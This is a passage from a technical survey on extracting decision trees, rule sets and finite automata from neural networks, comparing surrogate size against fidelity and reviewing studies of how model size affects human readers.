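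Those curves came from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk and a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart, neither of which was a neural network. Bastani and colleagues also extracted trees from three networks trained on medical data and measured fidelity by F1 score. This score has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the tree's positives that the network also labels positive with the share of the network's positives that the tree also labels positive. Their trees scored 0.956 on breast cancer (against 0.949 for CART), 0.997 on dermatology (against 0.964) and 0.842 on prostate cancer (against 0.820). They don't give the sizes of these trees.

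More samples also make the result more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and compared them in pairs. Corresponding nodes had identical tests 52% of the time with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% of the time with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even in the best case, about a third of the tests would be different if someone ran the extraction again.

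### VIPER

Extracting a tree from a controller presents another difficulty. A single wrong action can lead the tree into situations that the network never gets into, so recordings of the network contain no examples of how to recover. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats four steps:

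1. Let the current tree control the system, and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network is in control.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new tree on the combined data, giving more weight to states where a bad action is costly.

The weight of a state *s* is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

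where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from that state and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. The weight is large when the pole is about to fall, and small when it is upright and a push in either direction will do.

VIPER trains a new tree in each round instead of patching the old one, so the tree doesn't necessarily grow each round. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), the final output is the best tree from any round. VIPER learns from states that the tree's mistakes lead to, but it doesn't search for states where the tree and the network disagree. A state that the tree never reaches during training runs never enters the data, however badly the tree would act there.

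| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong, with one paddle and a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Atari Pong tree takes as input seven numbers that describe the ball and paddle, while the network it imitates takes the screen image. The tree's 769 nodes therefore do not include the computation needed to locate the ball on the screen.

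Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama also measured the smallest tree that reached each level of reward in Atari Pong. A reward of 0 means the player and opponent score equally often, and 21 is a perfect result. They compared VIPER with DAGGER, an older algorithm that collects data in the same way but treats all mistakes as equally bad.

| Reward | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
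| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, raising the score from 0 to 20 points took 96 more nodes, and raising it to 21 took another 642. Larger trees also take longer to verify. Calculating how much a game state can change before the tree's action changes took under 3 seconds for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree.

Still smaller trees may exist. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that an extracted tree performs poorly if a tree is a poor way to represent what the network does.

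These figures measure reward, which can be very different from fidelity. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama describe a corridor where the network walks left, then turns down just before the end to reach a prize. A policy that always goes left differs from the network in only one place but wins nothing. A policy that always goes right differs from it almost everywhere, yet reaches another prize nearly as large. VIPER's weights favour the second policy, which makes sense if the goal is a good controller, but that policy would be useless for understanding the network.

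### A failure that 50 games missed

The 31-node tree for toy Pong played 50 games without losing, each lasting the maximum of 250 steps. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama then used Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. They wrote the tree's tests and the ball's motion as constraints, and Z3 found a losing start near the edge of the screen. When the ball starts there, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

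The solver was looking for a lost game, not a disagreement with the network. But the network didn't have this failure, so the two controllers must have moved the paddle differently at some point. In that sense, the solver also found a counterexample to the surrogate's fidelity, which 12,500 steps of perfect play had not revealed.

The researchers repaired the tree by hand. They found a region where its action was clearly poor and added a node at the top that chose a safer action there. They then used Z3 to prove that the repaired tree never loses. One new test and one new leaf would bring the tree to 33 nodes. The repair probably added so few nodes because the new action only had to be safe. Matching the network throughout the region might have taken many more splits.

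Each check took less than five seconds but required exact equations for the ball's motion. No such equations were available for Atari Pong, so the researchers couldn't check the 769-node tree the same way. They also couldn't tell whether the toy Pong network had other failures of its own.

### Rule sets from deep networks

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extracts rules from a network one layer at a time. It first describes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, with rules such as "if neuron 2 is above 0.5 and neuron 1 is at most 0.6, class 1". It then describes each of those conditions in terms of the layer before, and continues back to the inputs. Finally, it merges all the rules by substitution.

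DeepRED uses a network's hidden layers to extract rules that are hard to find from inputs and outputs alone. One of its test networks computes the parity of eight bits, which an ordinary tree learner can model correctly only if it sees all 256 inputs.

The merging can make the number of rules grow very quickly. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each takes four rules to describe in terms of the previous layer. Substituting them in every combination turns the one rule into 4³ = 64. If each substituted rule has two conditions, the merged rules have six, and going back another layer, again with four rules per condition, turns each of them into 4⁶ = 4,096. The total is then 262,144 rules, minus any that DeepRED deletes because they contradict themselves.

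Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. It also learns rules that link each hidden layer to the output, but it then treats each rule's conditions as a single unit and learns directly from the inputs when they all hold. If that takes 4 rules, the original rule becomes those 4 instead of 64.

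The table gives the average number of rules and the fidelity for ECLAIRE, for a version of DeepRED that uses a newer tree learner, and for rules learned directly from the inputs and the network's outputs.

| Network's task | Direct | DeepRED version | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features out of ten | 1 rule, 53.0% | 9,150 rules, 88.1% | 87 rules, 91.4% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 22 rules, 93.0% | 4,141 rules, 92.3% | 48 rules, 94.7% |
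| Breast cancer, tumour type | 13 rules, 89.3% | 599 rules, 89.3% | 30 rules, 89.4% |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 58 rules, 85.4% | 5,143 rules, 81.0% | 396 rules, 87.4% |
| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 151 rules, 94.1% | 263 rules, 86.4% | 1,485 rules, 94.6% |
| 26 letters | 468 rules, 60.3% | 16,203 rules, 4.1% | 1,219 rules, 55.7% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the settings that performed best on the test data, so the fidelities may be slightly too high.

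The DeepRED version often produced thousands of rules with lower fidelity than a few dozen from another method. The number of rules also varied widely, averaging 9,150 on the XOR task with a standard deviation of about 16,000. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the merging. Small changes in the data can change the intermediate trees, and the substitutions multiply those differences.

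On the XOR task, even ECLAIRE's rule set is much larger than it needs to be. The correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is above 0.5, which two rules and a default can express. The network was right on 96.6% of test inputs, so those two rules would have matched it on the same inputs, while ECLAIRE's 87 rules matched it on 91.4%.

On the neutrino data, ECLAIRE had ten times as many rules as the direct method, but its fidelity was only half a point higher, a difference about as large as the variation between test runs. On the diagonal, ten times as many leaves would have removed nine-tenths of the error. ECLAIRE's rules contain about 8,600 conditions in total, compared with about 900 for the direct method. ECLAIRE's rules vote on the output, so a reader who finds one rule that applies still has to check for others that might outvote it.

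On the letters dataset, larger rule sets did tend to match the network more closely. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CART as the tree learner, the direct method's fidelity rose from 60.3% to 85.2%, and its rule count rose from 468 to 1,094. ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with 3,706 rules, and a variant that also learned from the input features reached 88.8% with about 4,800. Because the network distinguishes 26 classes, even a good summary of it would need many more rules than a summary of a two-class network.

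### Rules for where two models differ

In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) compare two models by building a surrogate tree for each and listing a rule for every region where the trees give different outputs. The F1 score measures how well these rules predict where the original models disagree, not the fidelity of either tree to its model.

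The two trees required 337 rules on average when built separately with a maximum depth of 6. A leaf of one tree can overlap many leaves of the other, and each overlap where the two leaves give different outputs needs its own rule. When the two trees shared their upper splits, the average fell to 21 rules, and the F1 score was about 15% lower.

Haldar and colleagues are among the few to report growth in a single refinement round. They split a leaf only if its inputs have mixed outputs and it lies in a region where the two trees differ. One round increased the average number of rules from 20.9 to 28.8. Precision, the share of predicted differences that were real, rose by 11%, while recall, the share of real differences that the rules predicted, fell by 15%. Adding a full level to the trees gave 41.0 rules and lower precision than the selective refinement.

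The *Supplementary Material* (2023) to the paper plots F1 score against the number of rules as the maximum depth rises from 3 to 10. The score typically improves with depth, but the separate trees often need more than 1,000 rules. At depth 10, trees with shared splits score almost as well on most tasks using far fewer rules.

In the supplement, separately built trees with a maximum depth of 6 had fidelities from 78.0% to 99.996% for the eight neural networks in the comparison. The network whose tree had the highest fidelity predicted incomes with an accuracy of 74.5%, and 74.7% of people in the data belonged to the same class. This suggests that the network predicted the same class for nearly everyone, in which case a tree with a single leaf would have matched it almost as well.

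### Where the curves flatten

The usual curve rises steeply and then flattens at a height that depends on the model and can even differ between parts of one network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, extract rules that predict one neuron from the neurons or pixels that feed into it. They give three rules for a neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, and measure a rule's complexity by counting the conditions it would contain if it used only "and" and "or".

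| Rule | Conditions when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.13% |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.043% |
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.025% |

Going from 1 condition to 12 removes two-thirds of the error. The next step adds more than 6,400 conditions and removes another 0.018 percentage points, although the rule is much easier to read as "at least 5 of these 13" than written out in full. For the final layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 neurons often predicted the output with over 99% accuracy. For the inner layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate.

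Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, use a surrogate tree to explain how a network classifies a single image. They divide the image into segments, hide different combinations of them, and fit the tree to the network's responses. A tree with one leaf for every combination is certain to have perfect fidelity on all these versions of the image, but it needs 256 leaves for 8 segments and more than a million for 20. Sokol and Flach compare this to extreme overfitting, since the tree stores the network's answer for each combination.

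A surrogate can also leave some inputs unexplained. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, built a tool that lets users set how faithful each rule must be, how many inputs it must cover and how long it can be. A short set of faithful rules may then cover only part of the network's behaviour, but users know which part.

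Many counterexamples can remain even when the curve is flat. On the neutrino data, a fidelity of 94.6% leaves about 1,400 disagreements in a test set of 26,000 events, so a refinement loop would have plenty of counterexamples to patch without using a solver to find more. Adding a separate rule for each would almost double the size of ECLAIRE's rule set. It would bring fidelity on those events to 100%, but if the new rules were narrow enough to leave other outputs unchanged, they would do little to improve fidelity on new events.

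## Pruning, merging and minimising a grown surrogate

Some methods make a surrogate smaller without changing any of its outputs, but they work only if the surrogate contains redundant parts. Any further reduction makes the surrogate disagree with the network on some inputs, often the rare ones that the refinement loop had just patched.

### Minimising a DFA

DFA minimisation merges two states if every continuation gives the same result from both. It returns the smallest DFA that accepts the same strings. *Optimal Hyper-Minimization* (Maletti and Quernheim, 2011) reports that the fastest algorithm takes time on the order of *n* log *n* for *n* states, so even a DFA with tens of thousands of states can be minimised quickly.

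Minimisation can shrink a DFA made by turning clusters of hidden states into DFA states, but not one from L*, which is already minimal. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained a network on one of the Tomita grammars and found that its hidden states formed eight tight clusters. Two of these clusters were accepting, and each symbol led from both to the same next cluster, so a DFA needs only one state for the pair. Minimisation reduced the eight states to five, the fewest possible for that language.

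### The smallest tree that matches a forest

Exact minimisation is much harder for trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a forest of voting trees on every possible input. They prove that finding this tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves.

Their algorithm uses the fact that the forest's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells, with a single output in each cell. A box of cells that all have the same output needs only one leaf, so its depth is 0. For any other box *B*, the algorithm looks for the best place to cut it in two:

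$$\Phi(B) = 1 + \min_{\text{cuts}} \max\{\Phi(B_{\text{left}}), \Phi(B_{\text{right}})\},$$

where Φ is the smallest possible depth. The algorithm stores each result so that it never solves the same box twice. With *h*<sub>*j*</sub> thresholds on feature *j*, the number of boxes is

$$\prod_j \frac{(h_j+1)(h_j+2)}{2}.$$

Five thresholds on each of ten features give about 17 trillion boxes. The algorithm can rule out most of them without solving them, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

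Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep, for six datasets with 7 to 17 features. Finding the shallowest tree took 7 seconds on average, and finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 234 seconds. The slowest dataset, on breast cancer, took 39 seconds for depth and 23 minutes for leaves. A faster version, which guarantees an exact match to the forest but not the smallest tree, averaged 0.28 seconds and produced about 20% more leaves than necessary.

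| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, smallest depth | Smallest-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Average of all six | 51.2 | 227.1 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

The exact tree can be much smaller than the forest, as it is for the pulsar data, or much larger. The last column shows the results after Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training examples on one side. The average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33, and test accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points on any dataset. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training example, because no training example reached the removed branches.

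Most of the leaves in the exact trees therefore covered regions without data. Some of these regions contain only impossible inputs, such as patients who are both male and pregnant. A counterexample search that isn't limited to realistic inputs would soon find disagreements between the pruned tree and the network in these regions.

The same algorithm could minimise a surrogate tree grown by a refinement loop, by treating it as a forest with one tree. This would remove splits that a better arrangement makes unnecessary but preserve the effect of every patch.

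### Pruning removes the patches

Cost-complexity pruning, the usual way to shrink CART trees, gives up some fidelity for a smaller tree. Applied to a surrogate tree *T*, it minimises

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha|T|,$$

where *R*(*T*) is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network disagree, |*T*| is the number of leaves, and α is the penalty for each leaf. For every internal node *t*, it calculates how much disagreement each removed leaf would cost if a single leaf replaced the whole branch *T*<sub>*t*</sub> below that node:

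$$g(t) = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}.$$

*R*(*t*) is the disagreement when a single leaf replaces the branch, and *R*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the disagreement when the full branch is kept. The method removes the branch with the lowest *g*, recalculates *g*, and repeats until the lowest *g* is above α.

In the invented diabetes tree, the patch for people aged 61 or 62 grew the tree from three leaves to seven. Suppose the patched tree matches the network everywhere, 5 people in 10,000 fall within the exception, and 20% of people are over 50 with a body mass index above 30. Replacing the patch with one leaf adds 0.0005 to the disagreement and removes four leaves, so *g* is 0.000125. Collapsing the remaining three leaves into one would then add 0.2 and remove two leaves, so *g* is 0.1. Pruning with any α between these two values restores the original three-leaf tree, with a fidelity of 99.95%.

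If the refinement loop then resumes, it can find the same exception and add the same patch, which the next round of pruning will remove. Pruning removes rare exceptions first because they contribute so little to *R*. A user can break the cycle by stopping the loop at 99.95%, keeping a list of known exceptions beside the tree, or giving the exception more weight in *R* so that the patch survives. TREPAN's size limit also avoids the cycle, but leaves later disagreements unpatched.

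### Allowing finitely many errors

Hyper-minimisation makes a similar trade-off for DFAs by looking for the smallest DFA that differs from the original on only finitely many strings. Two states are almost equivalent if they give different results on only finitely many continuations. The method can merge a state into an almost equivalent one if only finitely many strings lead to the state it removes. The number of errors from a single merge is the number of those strings multiplied by the number of continuations on which the two states differ.

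This works very well on the invented network that should accept multiples of 4 but also accepts length 6. Its exact DFA has a chain of seven states leading into a loop of four. Only the empty string leads to the starting state. The loop state for lengths 8, 12, 16 and so on is almost equivalent to the starting state, since the two differ only on the continuation aaaaaa. Making that loop state the new start disconnects the chain and leaves the four-state DFA that the designers intended, which L* never proposed and which makes one error.

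The same holds for any finite number of exceptions. If a DFA with *N*<sub>0</sub> states matches the network on all other inputs, hyper-minimisation returns a DFA with at most *N*<sub>0</sub> states, however many states the exceptions added.

The choice of merges affects the number of errors. In an example from Maletti and Quernheim, a DFA with 14 states can shrink to 11. The best choice makes 7 errors, the earlier algorithms make 16, and the worst choice makes 29. In another example, with two letters and one part of the DFA accepting all strings of length 20, the earlier algorithms make over a million errors, while the best choice makes two. Maletti and Quernheim's algorithm finds the choice with the fewest errors, but its running time grows with the square of *n*, compared with *n* log *n* for the earlier algorithms. Setting both a maximum size and a maximum number of errors makes the problem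 harder, and *On minimising automata with errors* (2011) proves that this version is NP-complete.

Finitely many errors can still include most of the inputs that matter. If a network accepts only the words in a dictionary, it accepts finitely many strings, so hyper-minimisation can reduce the DFA to a single state that rejects everything. Hyper-minimisation also can't remove an error that follows a pattern and affects infinitely many strings. In Maletti and Quernheim's tests on random automata, many DFAs became considerably smaller with few errors, but those that were initially largest lost very few states and had more errors.

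### Approximating a weighted automaton

A weighted automaton gives each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. These numbers can be arranged in an infinite table called a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, much like the table L* fills in. The rank of this matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that produces the values exactly.

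*A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) began the systematic study of smaller automata that produce nearly the same values. The matrix has a list of singular values, σ<sub>0</sub> ≥ σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ …, which measure how much each further state can contribute. If **H** is the matrix of the original automaton and **R** is the matrix of any automaton with *k* states, then

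$$\|\mathbf{H} - \mathbf{R}\| \ge \sigma_k.$$

*Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) uses a classical theory of such matrices to find the best smaller automaton when the alphabet has one letter. The error ‖**H** − **R**‖ also limits how much the value of any individual string can change, because the column for the empty suffix contains each string's value once.

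Suppose a two-state automaton gives a string of *n* a's the value 0.5<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.01 × (−0.5)<sup>*n*</sup>. Its second singular value, σ<sub>1</sub>, is about 0.0085, so the best one-state automaton changes no string's value by more than that amount. Deleting the second term would give an error of 0.0133.

For weighted automata more generally, *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (2017) rewrites the automaton in a standard form derived from the singular values and then truncates it. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) starts from a language model over a one-letter alphabet rather than from an existing automaton. It extracts a weighted automaton of a chosen size whose error approaches the best possible for that size.

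These guarantees apply only to values, so if a user accepts strings whose value is above a cutoff, a string close to the cutoff can still go from accepted to rejected, or the reverse. The theory also requires the squares of all the values to have a finite sum, which excludes any DFA that accepts infinitely many strings and gives each a value of 1.

### Merging similar states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, begin with an automaton that is far too large and shrink it. They build a tree with one state for every prefix of some sample strings and then, like Slimi and colleagues, merge states that have the same output and similar hidden states. The cosine similarity of the hidden states must be above 1 − κ. Finally, they minimise the result. For the language that consists of "ab" repeated any number of times, the size depends heavily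 on κ:

| κ | States before minimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 28 | Memorises the sample |
| 0.01 | 11 | Correct, and minimisation reduces it to 2 states |
| 0.4 | 4 | Correct and almost minimal |
| 0.5 | 2 | Accepts only the empty string |

The correct minimal DFA and the useless one in the last row both have two states, so size alone can't show whether merging has gone too far.

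Merrill and Tsilivis extracted DFAs for all seven Tomita languages using 300 sample strings of 10 symbols each. Six of the DFAs were perfect on test strings of up to 50 symbols. The seventh averaged 99.62% accuracy and was fully correct in three of five runs. The smallest DFAs for each language had one to four states.

Their DFAs generally shrank with more data, whereas surrogates grow in a refinement loop. This is partly because their networks had learned the languages perfectly, so additional strings revealed no errors for the DFAs to reproduce.

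*AdaAX* (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022) also builds an automaton by merging. It collects small sets of hidden states that follow particular patterns in the input, then gradually combines the sets, so users can choose how much fidelity to give up for a simpler automaton. The paper reports higher fidelity and significantly smaller automata than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. Unlike minimisation, merging by similarity can change the output on strings outside the sample.

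### Choosing from several sizes

A surrogate is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative improves on its size or fidelity without being worse on the other. In the invented example, L* proposed DFAs with 2, 5 and 11 states and fidelities of 75%, 77% and 100%. Among themselves, all three are Pareto-optimal. The four-state DFA from hyper-minimisation has a fidelity of 99%, so it is both smaller and more faithful than the five-state one. The remaining options have 2, 4 and 11 states, and the 11-state DFA is worth using over the four-state one only if the error at length 6 matters to the reader.

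*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) finds such options automatically. The user defines which surrogates are allowed and how to score them on ease of understanding and match to the model. A solver then searches for surrogates with the best combinations of the two scores.

This can reveal options that a fixed penalty on size would miss. For example, no penalty selects the five-state DFA from L*'s three original DFAs, because any penalty low enough for it to score better than the two-state DFA also lets the 11-state DFA score better than it.

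A surrogate's match to the network is measured only on sample inputs, so new counterexamples can change which surrogates are Pareto-optimal. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that no alternative be better by a small amount. A surrogate can therefore qualify even when a much better one exists.

### More compact representations

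A different kind of surrogate can sometimes describe the same behaviour in less space. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2024) uses trees with slanted splits to imitate the last layers of an image classifier with 16 classes. A 39-node tree misclassified 7.90% of test images, compared with 6.79% for the network. A 31-node tree, with exactly one leaf for each class, misclassified 9.56%.

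The node counts understate how much there is to read. The larger tree has 19 splits and uses 1,366 features, so each split combines an average of at least about 72 features. Those features are outputs of the network's earlier layers, which the tree does not explain.

Several small DFAs can replace a large one. Suppose a network accepts a string if its number of a's is a multiple of 3, its number of b's is a multiple of 5 and its number of c's is a multiple of 7. A single DFA needs 105 states to track all three counts, but three DFAs, one per count, need only 15 in total. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) search for sets of DFAs that together fit labelled examples, where a set accepts a string only if every DFA in it does. One version of their method minimises the total number of states and breaks ties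 in favour of DFAs of similar size.

Such a set can keep an exception separate from the rule. If a network wrongly rejects one string of length *m*, one DFA can describe the rule and another, with *m* + 2 states, can reject only that string. This doesn't reduce the total number of states, but a reader can understand the rule without following the exception. But readers have to combine the DFAs' outputs themselves, and the interactions can be hard to follow if the DFAs don't correspond to separate ideas.

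Nondeterministic automata can follow several transitions at once and accept if any path succeeds. Alternating automata can also require every path to succeed. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata*, notes that alternating automata can be exponentially smaller than nondeterministic ones and doubly exponentially smaller than DFAs. Five alternating states can correspond to as many as 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4 billion) DFA states. But a reader has to follow many paths at once, and these automata are harder to minimise. According to *Hyper-Minimization for Deterministic Register Automata* (2026), minimisation is already PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata, so no efficient general method is known.

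A short program can be even smaller. "Accept if the length is 6 or a multiple of 4" replaces all eleven states of the invented network's exact DFA. But programs are much harder to check. An algorithm can determine whether any two DFAs accept the same strings, while no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs.

### Training the network to fit a small surrogate

Researchers can also change the network so that a small surrogate fits it better. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, build on a method that adds a penalty to the network's training objective:

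$$\min_\theta \sum_n \mathcal{L}(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

The first term measures the network's errors. For the second, the method fits a decision tree to the network's predictions and sets Ω to the average number of tests an input passes through in that tree. A small change in the network's weights can abruptly change the tree's shape, so ordinary training can't use Ω directly. Instead, a separate small network learns to estimate Ω from the weights.

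A strong penalty makes the network too simple and less accurate. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions that people already recognise, such as patients who have had surgery and those who haven't, and fit a separate tree to each. Penalising the sum of the path lengths made some trees trivial while others stayed complex. Penalising only the most complex region avoided this but took about 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as other methods, apparently because the trees for different regions alternately grew and shrank. Their final version penalises a few of the most complex regions at a time.

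The penalty does little to discourage rare exceptions. A branch with 64 leaves, six tests deep, adds only 0.006 to the average path length if one input in 1,000 reaches it. The trees also use only training inputs, so the network can still behave in complicated ways on other inputs, which a counterexample search might test.

In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) give a recurrent network a fixed number of learned states. After each symbol, the network moves to one of these states or to a weighted blend of them. When they allowed 50 states, GRUs trained on five of the Tomita languages used only the minimum number, and the DFAs extracted from them were correct.

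State regularisation improved accuracy when the network could blend states, but reduced it when the network had to select a single state, which makes it more like a DFA. When reading images of digits one pixel at a time, an LSTM without state regularisation had an error rate of 1.5%. With 100 states, blending reduced this to 0.8%, while two versions that select a single state had error rates of 4.1% and 6.7%. On film reviews, the error rate was 10.3% without state regularisation, 9.2% with blending, and about 11% with single states.

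An LSTM also has a separate memory, which its learned states may not reflect. On balanced parentheses, Wang and colleagues' LSTM used mainly two states, "accept" and "reject", and counted the nesting depth in its memory. Although trained on nesting up to depth 5, it had an error rate of 0.1% on strings nested 10 to 20 deep, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary LSTM. A two-state diagram of this network would leave out the counting, which is the main thing it learned.

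Adding noise during training can also produce clear states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández used noise to push active neurons towards one of two extreme values, which is why the networks' hidden states formed such tight clusters. On two languages, the networks remained 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols after training on strings of at most about 100.

Training the network for longer can sometimes shrink the extracted automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network after 2 and 20 passes through its training data. The network was already perfect on the development set after 2 passes, but after 20 they could extract the correct DFA from far fewer strings. For six of the seven languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall with more training, despite some sudden increases.

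*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* follows this process in a network learning parity from sequences of up to 10 bits. The extracted automaton first grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data. Its states then merged until it was finite, and the network could then handle sequences of any length. Every one of the 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on all later outputs. The paper's theory predicts that states merge only if the training data gives them the same outputs after every continuation, so longer training won't remove states that the network needs for exceptions in its training data.

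## Studies of how size affects human readers

Larger models slow people down, but how much depends on the task. Following one input through a tree requires reading only a single path, so the tree can grow a great deal before this becomes much harder, while describing what the tree does overall requires reading all of it. Researchers have tested people on both tasks, and on predicting how the output changes when the input changes. Most of the models tested had at most a few dozen nodes or ten rules, so the results may not apply to the much larger surrogates that refinement loops can produce.

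### Following one input

A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given input without a computer. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested this and other skills in 69 researchers, university staff and students, most of whom had some training in data mining. Their 11 trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, and had 3 to 11 leaves and at most 20 nodes. In the easiest task, respondents read an animal's attributes from a table and found its class in the tree. They were right 97.6% of the time and took an average of 17.8 seconds.

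Piltaver and colleagues varied one property of a decision tree at a time. The depth of the leaf respondents had to reach affected their speed more than the size of the tree did, but their accuracy hardly changed. Moving the answer one level deeper significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons. More leaves also slowed respondents, but only when the question wasn't trivial.

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and confirmed that they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold) and a tiny neural network, with worksheets for the arithmetic. The inputs were two to five numbers with labels such as "a" and "b". Participants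 were right 77% of the time for the tree, 64% for the logistic regression and 60% for the network, compared with 50% for guessing. If everyone either followed the tree correctly or guessed, about 54% followed it.

Slack and colleagues measured the work of following a model by counting operations. At each split in a tree, the reader looks up a value, checks whether the node is a leaf and compares the value with a threshold. The leaf takes two more operations, so reaching a leaf at depth *d* takes 3*d* + 2. In one example tree, a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, whatever the type of model, but trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a network. No tree or logistic regression in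 the study took that many operations, so either the length of the calculation or the type of model could explain the failures.

By this count, even very large trees should be simulatable. The larger of the two perfect-scoring Atari Pong trees that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted has 7,967 nodes. If it were perfectly balanced, its deepest leaves would be at depth 12 and take 38 operations to reach, only six more than a leaf at depth 10. Real trees are less balanced, so some paths would be longer. In a DFA, the number of steps depends only on the string's length. A string of 99 symbols takes 99 transitions whether the DFA has 5 states or 441, although finding each state in the larger diagram would presumably take longer. A person could therefore pass a test of simulatability on a surrogate with thousands of parts without knowing what it does in general.

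### Predicting the effect of a change

After participants had worked out an output, Slack and colleagues changed one of the input values slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for redoing them. They were right 77% of the time for the tree, 62% for the logistic regression and 54% for the neural network. The neural network result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Both questions were answered correctly by 64% of participants for the tree, 46% for the logistic regression and 36% for the network.

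In a harder version of this task, Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents which of an animal's attributes would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which didn't matter if the tree was to put the animal in a different class. Their accuracy was 87.7%, about ten points lower than when they only had to find the class, and they took 27.3 seconds on average. They spent some of the extra time clicking an answer for each level of the tree. Respondents with a doctorate in data mining were right 96% of the time, compared with 83% for students.

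Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found a similar difference with decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long breaks. Participants either chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one they were given, or decided whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation was correct. The questions about changes took 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. Lage and colleagues suggest that people work out the original recommendation before considering the change.

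### Questions about the whole model

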